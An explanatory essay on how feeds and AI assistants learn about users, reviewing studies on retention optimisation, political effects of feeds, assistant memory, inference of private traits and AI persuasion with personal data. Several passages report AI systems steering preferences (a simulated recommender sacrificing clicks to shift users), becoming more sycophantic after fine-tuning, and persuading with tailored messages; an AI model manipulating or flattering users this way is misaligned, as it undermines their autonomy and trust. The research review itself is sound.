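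Spotify's system comes closer to the worked example than any other well-documented real system, since it accepts fewer plays today in return for a habit later. Users may welcome that habit. The engineers also narrowed the system's search in advance, and their experiments suggest that a general-purpose method could need up to 120,000 times as much data. A feed is therefore unlikely to find a months-long strategy for changing someone's politics, at least with the methods Spotify compared. A change that takes only a few minutes would be far easier to find.

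Some companies do optimise for return visits. *Reinforcing User Retention in a Billion Scale Short Video Recommender System* (Cai, Zuo and colleagues, 2023) describes a system at Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video app, that learns to shorten the time between visits. Its discount factor is 0.95 per visit, so a gap about 14 visits away counts half as much as the next one. This is a long horizon by industry standards. The system affects the choice of videos only indirectly, by setting eight of the weights in the ranking formula, such as those on watch time and comments, each time a user requests more videos. After about 100 days, people opened the app 0.45 per cent more often than with the previous method, and next-day return was 0.053 per cent higher.

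Pinterest instead rewards behaviour within a session that predicts return visits, because the visits themselves are too rare and too delayed to train on directly (Wang, Ryzner and colleagues, 2026, *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning*). Among people who had barely used Pinterest for two weeks, the team looked for what distinguished the roughly 4 per cent who then became regular users. Saving posts and exploring related ones in depth were good signs, while skimming many topics was a bad sign once the team controlled for how much people had seen. These correlations don't show that the feed changed what users wanted, since someone who has just taken up knitting will save more patterns and come back more often whether or not the feed influenced her.

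The gains from planning within a session can be much larger. *RecoMind* (2025) reports that, in a test on a video platform, planning for the rest of the session instead of only the next video increased views of at least ten seconds by 15.81 per cent. Long-term gains are usually far smaller, and *ConAlign* (2026), from Kuaishou, calls retention "notoriously difficult to improve". Spending may be easier to influence than retention. *Reinforce Lifelong Interaction Value of User-Author Pairs for Large-Scale Recommendation Systems* (2025) reports that Kuaishou's revenue from its live-streaming feed rose by 38.64 per cent when it trained a system on the long-term value of relationships between viewers and live-streamers. The same method raised weekly retention on the short-video feed by only 0.021 per cent.

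The small gains suggest that planning further ahead has so far given these companies little extra control over how often people return. But the companies were comparing new systems with ones they had already refined for years, so the results don't show that feeds as a whole have little effect on how often people return. None of the tests measured whether users' tastes had changed.

### The sleep reminders that kept people up

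A feed can have lasting effects that nobody planned. In spring 2022, one of China's largest short-video platforms asked 28 celebrities to record short clips telling viewers that it was late and they should go to bed. For about a week, the platform ranked these clips slightly higher between 1 and 5 a.m. for a random 10 per cent of users. The boost ended for each user once one clip had appeared in her feed, which typically contained about 400 videos a day.

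Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026) compared 100,000 of these users with 100,000 others in *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*. During the campaign, late-night use was 14.75 per cent higher in the group with the boost, and overall use 2.18 per cent higher. These figures are averages for the whole group, although only 18 per cent of it received a reminder, compared with 2 per cent of the others. People who never opened the app at night showed no difference. The extra overall use faded after about six weeks, but late-night use was still 3.6 per cent higher in the eighth week after the campaign.

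Luo and colleagues conclude that the algorithm had been showing some people too little celebrity content to detect that they liked it. The reminders produced new data, and the algorithm responded by showing these users more of what they enjoyed. For the next eight weeks, their feeds contained relatively more videos about games, anime and sport, and fewer about books and cars. The categories that gained tended to be those that celebrity fans already watched. If this explanation is right, the algorithm detected a taste that these users already had.

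The randomisation makes the effect on use convincing, but the explanation is less certain. Luo and colleagues inferred the algorithm's update from what it later recommended. The shift in recommendations was also small, with celebrity videos rising from 2.03 per cent to about 2.06 per cent of the total during the campaign. The researchers expected the largest change among people who had previously seen a moderate amount of celebrity content. The estimates fit that pattern, but the differences between groups were not statistically significant.

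Habit could explain part of the result. Someone who stays up late for a week may find it easier to do so again, and people may prefer games to books at 3 a.m. More late-night viewing would then change the mix of videos even if neither the user's tastes nor the algorithm's estimate of them did. Luo and colleagues argue that habit would have led people to repeat their old viewing patterns, not change them, which is a fair objection to habit as the only explanation.

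Users in the boosted group also watched a larger share of what the feed offered them in almost every category. Either better choices by the algorithm or a change in users' tastes could explain this. To separate the two, the platform could have shown both groups the same randomly chosen videos after the campaign. If the groups had still watched different things, that would have shown a difference in their tastes.

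### Effects on political opinions

A change in what someone watches may not change her beliefs. She might watch hours of partisan videos because she finds them funny or wants to be annoyed. Researchers therefore have to measure opinions separately, and they have mostly found smaller effects than the public debate suggests.

The largest project took place on Facebook and Instagram around the 2020 US election. Guess, Malhotra and colleagues replaced some users' algorithmic feeds with chronological ones for three months (*How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?*, 2023). These users spent much less time on the platforms, but there was no significant change in how polarised they were. A related experiment on Facebook cut the share of posts from like-minded sources by about a third and also found no measurable effect on polarisation.

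Taking an algorithm away from people who have used it for years may not reveal how it originally affected them. Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, tested the opposite change. They built a YouTube-like site with real videos and gave people either balanced or slanted recommendations on a political issue. Across four experiments with nearly 9,000 participants, the slanted recommendations had no detectable effect on attitudes in the short term. The researchers argue that the burden of proof now lies with those who blame algorithms for polarisation, though they can't rule out effects from longer exposure or on a small group of vulnerable people.

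Feelings towards opponents appear easier to move than views on policy. In *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2024; published in *Science* in 2025), Piccardi and colleagues used a browser extension to reorder volunteers' X feeds for about a week. Some people saw more posts expressing antidemocratic attitudes or hostility towards the other party, and others saw fewer. Seeing fewer such posts warmed people's feelings towards the other party by about two points on a 100-point scale, and seeing more cooled them by about the same amount. This fits the earlier finding that Twitter's engagement ranking lowered readers' opinion of their political opponents.

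The effect was only two points, but the experiment lasted one week and used posts already available to each person's feed. A week is too short to tell whether the effect would keep growing or level off. The experiment shows what a feed could do if it selected for hostility, but not that X's algorithm does so in order to change anyone's feelings.

A longer experiment on X found an effect on opinions as well. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) assigned nearly 5,000 American users to an algorithmic or a chronological feed for seven weeks in 2023. People who switched from the chronological to the algorithmic feed became more conservative on some current issues, including the criminal investigations into Donald Trump and the war in Ukraine. The reverse switch had no comparable effect. Neither switch significantly affected which party people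 identified with or how they felt about the other side.

The researchers attribute this asymmetry to people continuing to follow conservative activists they had found through the algorithm, even after it was turned off. If so, the null results from Facebook and Instagram are less reassuring than they look, because turning off an algorithm wouldn't make people unfollow the accounts it had led them to. But Facebook in 2020 and X in 2023 were different platforms with different content, and the asymmetry can't explain why Liu and colleagues found no effect when they added slanted recommendations. Their participants may not have watched for long enough, or views on long-running policy debates may be harder to change than opinions about recent news.

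### Doubts about deliberate steering

Some people who worry about AI in general are unconvinced that recommenders manipulate anyone. *Aligning Recommender Systems as Cause Area*, by Vendrov and Nixon, originally claimed that feeds were "extremely addictive" and had side effects including political radicalisation. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, objected in a comment, and in 2021 Vendrov and Nixon added a note conceding that the evidence for concrete harms directly attributable to recommenders was "quite weak and speculative". For example, their estimate of the damage, a million years of healthy life annually, depended on the assumption that people would feel 1 per cent better while using a feed that served their real interests.

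Politics could also have become angrier without feeds changing anyone's preferences. A platform with hundreds of millions of users will always contain some appalling behaviour by the other side, and people can share the worst of it widely. Someone used to judging a group by the few dozen members she has met may conclude that most of them behave this way. This would mislead her about how common such behaviour is, and it could happen in a chronological feed too.

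Field evidence now goes somewhat further than it did in 2021, showing that changes to a feed can alter how much people use an app and that some can slightly shift political feelings and opinions. There is less evidence that feeds change tastes, and even the sleep-reminder study suggests discovery rather than a change in taste. Researchers did not find a system in any of these experiments that changed people because doing so would bring a later benefit.

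The simulation by Kasirzadeh and Evans suggests what such evidence might look like. Their recommender repeatedly showed left-wing users articles they were likely to ignore, and gained clicks only later. A company could search its logs for the same pattern, although it would have to exclude ordinary tests of users' interests, which also reduce clicks at first. It would then need to retrain the recommender without rewarding it for later clicks and see whether the pattern disappeared. Outsiders can't do this with published code alone, because they would also need the training data and a record of what each user saw.

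## What an AI assistant can learn about its user

Amina's click history could not show why she had started watching videos about extreme fasting, but she would probably explain why if she asked an AI assistant about fasting instead. A feed mostly collects users' reactions to things other people have made, whereas users also tell an assistant their reasons, plans and worries, and often attach documents.

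An AI assistant may also have access to its user's other accounts. ChatGPT can use stored files and connected apps such as Gmail to personalise its answers, according to OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*. The *ChatGPT — Release Notes* for August 2026 say that some paying users can have it act whenever a new email or Slack message arrives, and that it can work on some websites where the user has signed in.

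People also often reveal a great deal about themselves in passing when they ask assistants for help. For *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs*, Zaman and Garimella (2026) collected complete ChatGPT histories from more than a thousand volunteers in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan. A language model found personal information in 34.5 per cent of the 1.24 million messages. A quarter of those disclosures concerned work or education, 19 per cent habits and 12 per cent mood or personality, but only 1.5 per cent concerned age.

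A feed still has some advantages, because it can record hours of viewing a day, including things a user would never mention to anyone. An assistant used only to fix spreadsheets may learn very little about its user. But an assistant is better placed to learn what a user wants on reflection. For example, if Amina asks an assistant for help getting to bed earlier, it can learn that she would rather not watch the 1 a.m. videos that a feed records her watching.

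### What one request gives away

Suppose Amina tells an assistant that her marathon is in April, that she has been slow since the winter, and that a friend from her running club got faster after giving up breakfast. She asks for a cheap meal plan without breakfast that fits around her early shifts, which end in March.

| What Amina states | What the assistant might infer | What could be true instead |
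|---|---|---|
| She has been slow since the winter | She has put on weight | She is short of iron |
| Her friend got faster without breakfast | She wants to lose weight | She only wants to keep up with her friend |
| She works early shifts | She is a nurse | She works in a bakery |
| She wants cheap meals | She is short of money | She is saving for a holiday |

Some guessing is useful. A good coach would wonder about Amina's health before agreeing to the plan, and would ask. But if the software stores "Amina is trying to lose weight" as a fact, its later answers about recipes or holidays may build on a guess. What Amina says can also mislead. Her shifts will end, and her friend may have got faster by training harder, so even a perfect record of the conversation could be a poor basis for advice.

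### How assistants remember

Companies typically personalise an assistant by putting information about the user into the system prompt, the instructions a model receives before the user's message, as Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) explain in *PRISM-X*. The language model itself stays unchanged. For Amina, the added text might say that she is running a marathon in April and works early shifts until March. The model then answers much as if she had typed this herself.

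ChatGPT's memory, which carries information about a user between conversations, began in April 2024 as a list of short notes. OpenAI's *Dreaming* says that the software relied on strong cues to write a note, such as a user asking it to remember a trip. Users' records suggest that it needed much less prompting. Dash, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait*, examined 2,050 of these notes in histories donated by 80 users and found that users had explicitly requested only 4 per cent of them. They identified requests by searching for words such as "remember" and "save", so they may have missed a few, but hardly enough to change the conclusion.

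About half the notes contained psychological information, most often about what the user wanted, but also about their feelings and beliefs. One recorded a user's fear of failure over career decisions. OpenAI's policy was not to store sensitive details such as health information unless the user asked, yet 35 per cent of participants had health information in their notes.

Most notes were accurate. A language model compared them with everything the user had written and classified 77 per cent as repeating or paraphrasing it, 14 per cent as following logically from it, and 9 per cent as having weak support or none. Some of the apparently unsupported notes came from uploaded files that the model didn't have access to. Others went beyond what the user had said. One user asked for "bands like Nirvana", and ChatGPT recorded that the user liked Nirvana. That is a reasonable guess, but the user could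 have been making a playlist for somebody else.

OpenAI has since moved from separate notes to a background process that reads past chats and keeps rewriting a summary of them. The process can mark a planned trip to Singapore as over, so that the assistant stops suggesting restaurants there. The company's main argument for memory is convenience. In its example, a photographer asks what to buy for an underwater flash, and the assistant recommends a part that fits the camera and housing mentioned in past chats. Without memory, the assistant gives a long generic list, and the photographer has to check what is compatible.

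ChatGPT's factual recall on OpenAI's tests rose from 67.9 per cent in 2025 to 82.8 per cent in 2026, and its adherence to users' preferences rose from 55.3 to 71.3 per cent, according to Windows Report's *OpenAI Upgrades ChatGPT Memory With Smarter Recall and Better Personalization*. Dash and colleagues studied the older notes, so their accuracy figures may not apply to the new summaries.

Users can read and correct a summary of what ChatGPT remembers, but OpenAI warns that the summary may leave things out. Telling the assistant not to mention something again doesn't delete the original, and deleting a chat doesn't necessarily delete a note made from it. Even so, Amina can read a sentence about her supposed diet and object to it, which she couldn't do with the list of numbers in a feed's user model.

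### Inferring what users leave out

Language models can also infer facts that a user never states. In an early demonstration, *Beyond Memorization* (Staab et al., 2024) tested models on 520 real Reddit profiles that people had labelled with eight personal attributes. According to *SPARC* (2026), the models could infer personal information from the text without having memorised it in training. Removing names is a weak defence because a model can recognise a city from a landmark, an example from *Beyond PII* (2025).

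Zaman and Garimella tested this on private chats. They removed every message their software flagged for stating the user's age, gender, family role, religion or ethnicity. They had Llama 3.3, a language model from Meta, guess the age group, gender and country of 1,057 users from the remaining messages. They scored the guesses with F1, which combines how many of the model's guesses are right with how many people in each category it finds. A perfect score is 1. The model scored 0.86 for country, 0.76 for gender and 0.51 for age, compared with 0.26, 0.52 and 0.23 for always guessing the most common answer. For most users whose gender or country it got right, it had settled on the answer after reading a twentieth of their messages.

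The country result is less impressive than it looks because the filter didn't target place names, so a question about restaurants in Lagos could have stayed in, and many of the Brazilians wrote in Portuguese. The model's mistakes also followed stereotypes. It tended to take technical questions as a sign that the user was a man and fluent English as a sign that the user was American. It correctly identified only half of the women, about half of the Pakistanis, and none of the 59 people aged 45 or over. Guessing this way reduces privacy for users who fit the stereotypes and may give other users answers meant for someone else.

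For 212 of the Indian users, the researchers could compare the chats with search and viewing histories.

| F1 score | ChatGPT chats | YouTube videos watched | YouTube searches | Google searches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Education | 0.78 | 0.67 | 0.68 | 0.73 |
| Age group | 0.54 | 0.39 | 0.49 | 0.44 |
| Vote in 2024 | 0.52 | 0.29 | 0.43 | 0.46 |
| Gender | 0.88 | 0.86 | 0.89 | 0.90 |
| Income | 0.56 | 0.51 | 0.55 | 0.62 |
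| Religion | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.83 | 0.75 |

The videos people watched are the closest data here to what a feed has, and chats did better than them on everything except religion. The gender scores are high partly because 174 of the 212 people were men, so always guessing "man" would score about 0.74. Searches did as well as chats overall, so the assistant seems to be a good source of personal data but not a uniquely revealing one. The test also understates what a feed can do, because it had a language model read viewing histories. YouTube's own software can compare each viewer with millions of others, and it can predict what they will watch next without guessing their religion.

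In their 2026 study *The Neighborhood*, Yu, Simón and Wilson showed people profiles that a language model had written about them. Participants thought they were trying out a new social network. They spent at least five minutes posting, liking and following on a site where all the other users were bots. The researchers then told them that a language model could infer personal traits from this activity, and asked whether they wanted a report on themselves. About one in six declined.

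GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, wrote 218 reports across the 262 participants. It got gender right 78 per cent of the time and age group 43 per cent. It often guessed too young, which pleased several people. Other reactions ranged from "impressed" to "freaked out". Some participants had typed their region into their profile, so not every correct answer was an inference. Some had deliberately entered false details.

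Afterwards, 57 per cent of participants expected to think more carefully about what they did online. Yu and colleagues didn't check whether they did. Some may not have, given that some of the MIT students acted against their own stated privacy preferences.

### Simulating a particular person

An AI system can't predict much about what a particular person will think or do from her age and gender alone. To measure how much more detail helps, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, had an AI interviewer talk to 1,052 American adults for about two hours each. The participants also answered surveys and played games for real money. In the latest version of the work, the researchers gave each participant's material to Claude Opus 5.5, a language model from Anthropic, and told it to answer 150 social and political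 test questions as that person would. They withheld the participant's own answers to those questions.

| Source of the prediction | Answers matched |
|---|---|
| The most common answer among participants | 59.3% |
| Demographic details | 60.4% |
| Interview | 69.4% |
| Answers to other survey questions | 69.3% |
| Interview and survey together | 72.8% |
| The person's own answers two weeks later | 79.5% |

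Predicting people's answers from demographic details was hardly more accurate than assuming that everyone gave the most common answer. Adding the interview and survey closed about two-thirds of the gap between the accuracy of demographic predictions and how consistently people repeated their own answers. The interview transcripts averaged about 6,500 words. A regular user could easily type that much to an assistant within a few months, though rarely in such an orderly form.

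The same information did not help predict how people behaved in the games, which involved decisions such as how much money to share with a stranger. The average error was 0.29 with the interview and survey and 0.27 with demographics alone, compared with 0.21 for people's own repeat choices. This matters because steering someone depends on predicting what they will do as well as what they will say. An ordinary statistical model also matched 72.6 per cent of the survey answers, but unlike the language model, it had to learn from other participants' answers to the same questions.

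Other studies found less benefit from detailed personal data. In *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025), simulations built from such data were 74.8 per cent accurate, compared with 74.6 per cent for demographics alone and 62.9 per cent for random answers. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) reports that models predicting personality from a person's writing often stayed close to the population average. Such predictions are rarely far wrong, since most people are fairly average, so a low error doesn't show that the model understands the individual. The studies may disagree partly because they asked different questions. People's views on religion, family and politics tend to go together, so an interview probably reveals more about those views than about how generous someone will be with a stranger.

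### The case for a model of one's own

*Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (Gârbacea, 2026) argues for adapting models to individuals. Companies usually train a model on many people's ratings, combined into a single score. If 60 per cent of raters like direct answers and 40 per cent want caveats, the model learns to be direct, and the minority gets answers it likes less every time. Amina had the same problem when the feed ranked posts for the average viewer. Because the raters are disproportionately Western, educated and English-speaking, people elsewhere are more likely to get answers that don't suit them.

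A personal model could explain a diagnosis at the patient's level, or give an engineer less background without being asked each time. Gârbacea cites gains of 15 to 30 per cent on LaMP, a set of tests for personalised language models. To keep shared standards, Gârbacea would let models adapt their tone, detail and technical level, but not their facts or safety rules. Personalisation on political or emotional subjects would need extra safeguards.

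Gârbacea also warns that a system that knows a user's values and weak points could choose the appeal most likely to work on her, or gradually shift her preferences towards whatever is profitable. Even an honest assistant might suit her current views so well that she never has reason to revise them. Gârbacea considers these risks manageable, and answers the worry about manipulation by arguing that imposing the majority's preferences on everyone is manipulation too. That reply isn't convincing, because a model that treats everyone alike will suit some people badly but can't target one of them at a vulnerable moment.

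The benefits are easier to test than the dangers. Kirk and colleagues used ratings of AI answers that 1,500 people had given in 2023 to fine-tune a model, which means training it further. The training also learned a set of numbers for each person:

eᵢ = V · wᵢ

Here V is a collection of patterns shared by all users, and wᵢ is the mixture of them that best fits person i's ratings. The result, eᵢ, goes before the person's message and acts like a few extra words, though nobody can read it. It closely resembles the vector a feed keeps for each user.

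Two years later, 530 of these people came back and talked to four models side by side without knowing which was which. One model was fine-tuned on the user's own ratings, another was fine-tuned on everyone's pooled ratings, a third had only a written description of the user in its prompt, and the fourth had no extra training or information. People preferred both fine-tuned models to the other two, but the one trained on their own ratings was only slightly ahead of the one trained on pooled ratings.

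Most of the improvement therefore came from learning what people in general like. This weakens the case for personal models, though the test was hard because there were only about 46 ratings per person, all two years old, and the underlying model was small. Fine-tuning also made the models more sycophantic, meaning more likely to flatter or agree with the user. Participants said they would rather tell an assistant their preferences than have it infer them from their chat history or demographics.

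Kirk and colleagues also had GPT-4o play each participant in the same experiment. It reproduced the overall ranking of the models, but it predicted people's individual choices far less accurately than was possible given how consistent those choices were. A company that tested personalisation only on simulated users could easily misjudge what real users want.

### Five days of personalised advice

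PRISM-X measured which model people liked in a single sitting. *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, followed people over several days. Its analysis covers 992 participants who went to a chatbot for relationship advice for 15 to 20 minutes on each of five consecutive days. Each day had a set topic, such as personal boundaries or how participants showed affection.

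The researchers randomly divided participants into three groups. In the control group, the chatbot kept nothing from one day to the next. In the memory group, its prompt included a summary of the earlier conversations. In the survey group, it had a profile of the participant from the start. Another language model had written the profile from a long questionnaire about the participant's personality, life events and hobbies. Everyone had filled in the questionnaire, but the chatbot used it only in this group.

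| Outcome | Over the five days | Difference with personalisation |
|---|---|---|
| Closeness to the chatbot | Rose in all groups | None found |
| Self-reported depth of disclosure | Rose in all groups | None found |
| Disclosures counted in the messages | Rose in all groups | Rose faster with memory |
| Reported uptake of advice | Rose in all groups | Lower after the first day in both personalised groups |
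| Regret about sharing information | Measured once, at the end | None found |

Participants clearly noticed the personalisation, so a failure to notice it doesn't explain why it had no effect on closeness. Whichever version they had, people found the chatbot more competent and useful as the days went by. By the end, all groups were more willing to say that sharing intimate information with an AI is acceptable.

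Repeated use seems to have mattered more than personalisation, but the trial can't show that the chatbot caused the increases. No group spent the five days without a chatbot, so part of the change could have come from answering the same questions every day. The tasks' topics may also have mattered, because describing an ideal relationship probably calls for less disclosure than discussing a particular person who drains your energy. The trial was also designed to detect moderate differences between groups, so it could have missed small ones.

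After the first day, both personalised groups reported being less inclined than the control group to take the chatbot's advice, by roughly a third to two-fifths of a standard deviation. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that people may resent a chatbot that seems to know them too soon, but the memory group's chatbot had no memories to use on the first day. It did have the same instructions on how to personalise as the survey group's chatbot, and the researchers acknowledge in a footnote that these may explain the difference. By the fifth day, the survey group had made up roughly half of its gap with the control group.

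The results on participants' comfort with asking other people for advice are harder to interpret. Akbulut and colleagues report that it fell in the control and memory groups, while the survey group stayed as comfortable asking friends and experts. They suggest that a chatbot working from a questionnaire feels more like a machine and so is less of a substitute for a friend, but the trial didn't test that explanation. In a separate task at the end, participants judged the chatbot's suggestions for using a household object, and personalisation didn't make them accept more of the impossible ones.

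The number of disclosures rose about 60 per cent faster with memory than without it, although people in the memory group didn't report deeper or more intimate conversations. The average count over the whole trial was 3.34 with memory and 3.04 without, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. The faster rise was significant, but it came from an exploratory analysis that didn't correct for the number of outcomes tested, so it needs repeating. If the result holds up, the effect could reinforce itself, because a user who discloses more gives the assistant more to remember. The five-day trial was too short to show whether the effect would level off.

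## Whether knowing the person makes an AI more persuasive

An assistant could learn a lot about Amina and still be no better at changing her mind. In the five-day trial by Akbulut and colleagues, people whose chatbot knew something about them were, if anything, less inclined to take its advice. But that chatbot wasn't trying to promote a particular view. Other researchers have told AI systems to persuade people, and compared systems that had personal data about those people with systems that didn't. Advertisers were trying something similar before chatbots could write.

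### Advertisements matched to personality

*Psychological Targeting as an Effective Approach to Digital Mass Persuasion* (Matz, Kosinski and colleagues, 2017) describes three Facebook campaigns that reached more than 3.5 million people. Facebook let advertisers select people by what they had liked, but not by personality. The researchers had a database of millions of users' likes and personality test scores, which showed, for example, that people who liked "Stargate" tended to be introverted and people who liked "Making People Laugh" tended to be extraverted. The researchers aimed advertisements at people with the likes most typical of each group.

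In the largest campaign, women saw advertisements for a beauty retailer written for either introverts or extraverts. The roughly 1.58 million who saw one that matched their presumed personality made 238 purchases, and the 1.55 million who saw the other kind made 152. The purchase rate was 54 per cent higher with matching, at about 15 per 100,000 women instead of 10. The retailer paid about £8 per purchase with matching and nearly £13 without, so the method was commercially valuable, even though the difference was only one extra purchase for every 19,000 women.

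Some of that difference may have come from mismatched advertisements putting people off. A campaign for a puzzle game instead compared a tailored advertisement with the company's usual one. The game was installed by 0.37 per cent of people shown the tailored advertisement and 0.32 per cent of those shown the usual one. Both advertisements went to the same fairly introverted audience, so the tailored one may have done better just because it was better written, although the researchers report evidence that this wasn't the whole explanation.

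Eckles, Gordon and Johnson objected that Facebook had not shown the advertisements at random. Its software tries to show each advertisement to the people in an audience who are most likely to respond, so the introverts who saw one version may have differed from those who saw the other. *The A-B Test Deception*, a seminar abstract, explains that the same problem affects the testing tools platforms offer to advertisers. In *Reply to Eckles et al.*, Matz, Kosinski and colleagues agree that such software can undermine field studies but think it very unlikely to explain their results.

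The campaigns are reasonable evidence that matching sells more, but they don't reliably show how much more. Facebook's software learns separately who responds to each advertisement, so even if matching had no effect, it could have produced the result by finding better customers specifically for the matched combinations. Finding keener shoppers for one advertisement would not explain the result, because that advertisement's sales would then have risen with both audiences, and they didn't.

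Cambridge Analytica, a political consulting firm, used Facebook data on 50 million voters to target advertisements during the 2016 US presidential election, and the press wrote extensively about the power of such methods to sway elections. Hackenburg and Margetts (2024), in *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*, note that the effectiveness of this targeting has been hard to establish. Some studies found little or no effect, while others found an advantage on particular issues. The firm's possession of the data was a serious privacy matter, but not evidence that the advertisements had changed many votes.

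### Giving the profile to a language model

Advertisers used to need a person to write each version of a message. A language model can write a new one for every reader, which makes it much cheaper to act on a detailed profile.

In *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale*, Matz, Teeny and colleagues (2024) tested messages written by ChatGPT and its predecessor GPT-3 on 1,788 people. Most of their experiments compared messages aimed at different traits, but the last compared personalised advertisements with generic ones. For that experiment, the researchers invited back 297 people who had taken a personality test six to nine months earlier. They picked the trait on which each person was most unusual and asked ChatGPT to write an advertisement aimed at someone like that.

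Participants rated the personalised advertisement for a weekend in Rome 0.24 points higher on a seven-point scale, and said they would spend $58 more on the trip. The differences for Nike trainers were not statistically significant. Across all the experiments, 20 of 33 effects were significant. Nobody bought anything. In an earlier experiment where each person saw only one version of a message, matching the message to the person improved the ratings but had no clear effect on how much people said they would pay.

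Simchon, Edwards and Lewandowsky (2024), in *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting*, also found an advantage for political advertisements tailored to personality. A later study, *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage*, found that the advantage remained when people were warned.

In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) used debates, which are a harder test than ratings. They recruited 900 Americans to debate questions such as whether students should wear school uniforms. Each person argued an assigned side for about ten minutes against either another participant or GPT-4, an OpenAI model released in 2023. Some opponents received six facts about the person they were debating: gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment and political affiliation.

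GPT-4 with these facts had 81.2 per cent higher odds than a human opponent of increasing the participant's agreement. That figure combines the effect of facing an AI with the effect of personal data. Without the facts, GPT-4's odds were 21.9 per cent higher than a human's, a difference that could easily have been chance. Dividing 1.812 by 1.219 gives about 1.49, so personal data raised GPT-4's odds by roughly half. Human opponents did no better with the facts than without them.

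Hackenburg and Margetts found no benefit from targeting messages to the reader. GPT-4 wrote 200-word messages on four political issues, some generic and some targeted using up to nine facts about the reader. The targeted messages shifted opinion by 4.83 points on average and the generic ones by 6.20, a difference that was not statistically significant. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) likewise found that neither customised nor interactive messages were clearly more persuasive than a generic one.

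By far the largest test is *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* by Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025). In three experiments, 76,977 British adults discussed 707 political issues with 19 language models. Before the conversation, some models received the participant's level of agreement with a statement and the participant's own explanation of that view. The researchers also trained some models on conversations that included this information and nine further facts about each participant. Personalisation added an average of 0.43 points on a 100-point scale, and no personalisation method added more than one point in any experiment.

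| Experiment | What the AI knew | Advantage over the same kind of AI without personal data |
|---|---|---|
| Ratings of advertisements for Rome | One personality trait | 4 points out of 100 |
| Debates with GPT-4 | Six demographic facts | About 6 points |
| Political messages by GPT-4 | Up to nine demographic and political facts | −1.4 points, not significant |
| Political conversations with 19 models | The person's view and reasons, sometimes with nine other facts | 0.4 points |

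The table converts every scale to 0–100. The rows are only roughly comparable, because the first measures how good people thought an advertisement was and the others measure how much people agreed with a claim. The figure for the debates is also an estimate. With personal data, GPT-4 raised agreement by 0.36 points more than a human did on a five-point scale, which is 9 points out of 100. Judging by the odds, about two-thirds of that difference came from the personal data.

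### Odds ratios and percentage points

An increase of 81 per cent in the odds sounds as if it must contradict an increase of 0.43 points. Part of the difference is only in the units. If an event has probability p, its odds are p/(1 − p). Multiplying the odds by a ratio R gives a new probability:

new p = R × p / (1 − p + R × p)

An odds ratio (R) of 1.5 is close to the benefit of personal data in the debates. If half of people would have agreed anyway, this ratio raises agreement to 60 per cent, a gain of ten percentage points. If one person in 10,000 would have bought the product anyway, as in the beauty campaign, it adds one buyer for every 20,000 people.

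The debate paper also reports that personalised GPT-4 was more persuasive than a human 64.4 per cent of the time. This figure restates the 81.2 per cent increase in odds as a probability (1.812/2.812 = 0.644). It excludes cases where the two were equally persuasive, and it does not mean that GPT-4 changed the minds of 64 per cent of participants.

Even on a common scale, 6 points is far more than 0.4. But the estimate from the debates is very imprecise, because there were only 150 debates with each version of GPT-4. The comparison between the versions had a p-value of 0.04, which implies a 95 per cent confidence interval for the benefit of personal data from nearly nothing to about 12 points. The interval from the large experiments, 0.22 to 0.64 points, fits inside it. Small experiments that reach statistical significance also tend to overestimate the effect, so for political arguments the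 smaller figure is the better guide.

### Why personal data adds so little

Suppose there are two arguments for a policy. Half the public would move 12 points on hearing argument A and 8 on hearing argument B, and the other half the reverse. A system that knows nothing about its audience moves people 10 points on average whichever argument it uses. If it knows enough to pick the better argument for each person with probability a, the average becomes 12a + 8(1 − a). More generally, if g is the difference between the better and the worse argument,

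gain from personal data = g × (a − ½).

With perfect knowledge of the person, the gain here is 2 points. If the system picks correctly 60 per cent of the time, the gain is 0.4 points, about the same as in the large experiments. If it is wrong more often than right, it does worse than it would by ignoring the person.

A small gain could therefore mean that a is close to a half, because the profile contains little information or the model uses it badly. It could also mean that g is small, because a good argument works about equally well on most people.

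Teeny and Matz favoured thin profiles as the explanation, arguing that Hackenburg and Margetts had used simple demographic facts where rich psychological data might have worked. Hackenburg and Margetts (2024), in *Reply to Teeny and Matz*, answered that facts such as party, race and age strongly shape political attitudes and are what campaigns actually have. Teeny and Matz have a point, since demographic details barely helped Claude Opus 5.5 predict people's survey answers.

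But in Hackenburg and Margetts's experiment, messages based on nine facts about a person were about as persuasive as messages based on one, with no measurable difference. A lack of personal data is an even weaker explanation for the results of the large experiments, because participants had told the model in their own words why they held their view. An assistant's user might reveal much the same. Months of conversation would reveal more, but participants' reasons were the personal data most obviously relevant to an argument, and they made very little difference.

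In some studies, models have used profiles badly. When Matz and Teeny's team gave ChatGPT several traits at once, it wrote a separate sentence for each, so they used one trait per person. Hackenburg and Margetts suspect that GPT-4 reduces a group to its most typical member and so writes stereotyped messages. On sanctions against China, GPT-4's targeted messages were about 40 per cent less persuasive than its generic ones.

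Tailored messages are less persuasive when they get the reader wrong. Messages that Hackenburg and Margetts deliberately tailored to the wrong attributes shifted opinion by only 3.12 points, half as much as generic ones. *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (2026) reports a similar result for charity appeals. Those tailored to the wrong person consistently did worst, while correctly tailored ones raised more than generic ones in only one of two studies. An assistant that guesses its user's age or nationality from stereotypes could easily make itself less persuasive.

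Better models may use profiles more skilfully, and researchers are working on this. *Learning to Retrieve User History and Generate User Profiles* (2026), for example, trains software to find the useful parts of a person's history. But in the 2025 experiments, training models on personal data raised persuasion by less than a point, so clumsy prompts can't fully explain the small effect.

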